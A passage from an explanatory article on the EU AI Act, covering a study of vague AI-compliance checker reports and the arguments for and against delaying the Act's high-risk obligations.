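The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution is justified, because the legal answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 didn't give the reader a step to carry out.

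Tao and colleagues selected the tools in September 2025, before the Omnibus changed the dates, and did not try to establish the correct legal answer for every report. Their results support using the tools for initial orientation, but they warn that relying on the tools for more than that could create "a false sense of compliance". A buyer who sees a checker's report in a sales presentation should treat it as the seller's statement, because the seller supplied the information.

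### The argument over the delay

The first argument for the delay is that the Act requires a system to be accurate and robust but doesn't say how accurate. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn those requirements into tests. If the duties had begun in August 2026, the Dutch company would have had to write its own tests and judge its own results. There would have been thousands of declarations that no inspector could easily compare.

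The amending law cites late standards and guidance, and the late appointment of national authorities, as reasons for the delay. The European Commission had proposed to start the duties only once standards and guidance were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which lets companies plan and stops a late standard from postponing the duties indefinitely. The standards may still not be ready by then, in which case companies will ask for another delay.

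Critics can answer that the delay also rewards governments for missing their own deadline. For 16 more months, companies can sell high-risk systems as compliant while authorities have no right to see the file they would need to check that claim. The exemption for older systems makes this worse, because a company that launches a stand-alone system in those months can keep it outside the rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

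For most stand-alone systems, the delay postpones the duty to keep evidence that an inspector could later demand. It doesn't postpone an outside check before sale, because the Act never required one. Companies could have started keeping some of this evidence without harmonised standards, for example by recording which data they tested on and the system's error rates for men and women. The argument for waiting is much stronger for formal assessments and CE marks than for these basic records, and lawmakers could have postponed only the assessments and marks.

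Whether the extra time is useful will depend on what happens in 2027. The Commission must publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August and guidance on monitoring AI systems after they are sold by 2 September. Existing notified bodies for regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. If most countries still have no inspectors by then, those countries will not be ready to check the first declarations of conformity.
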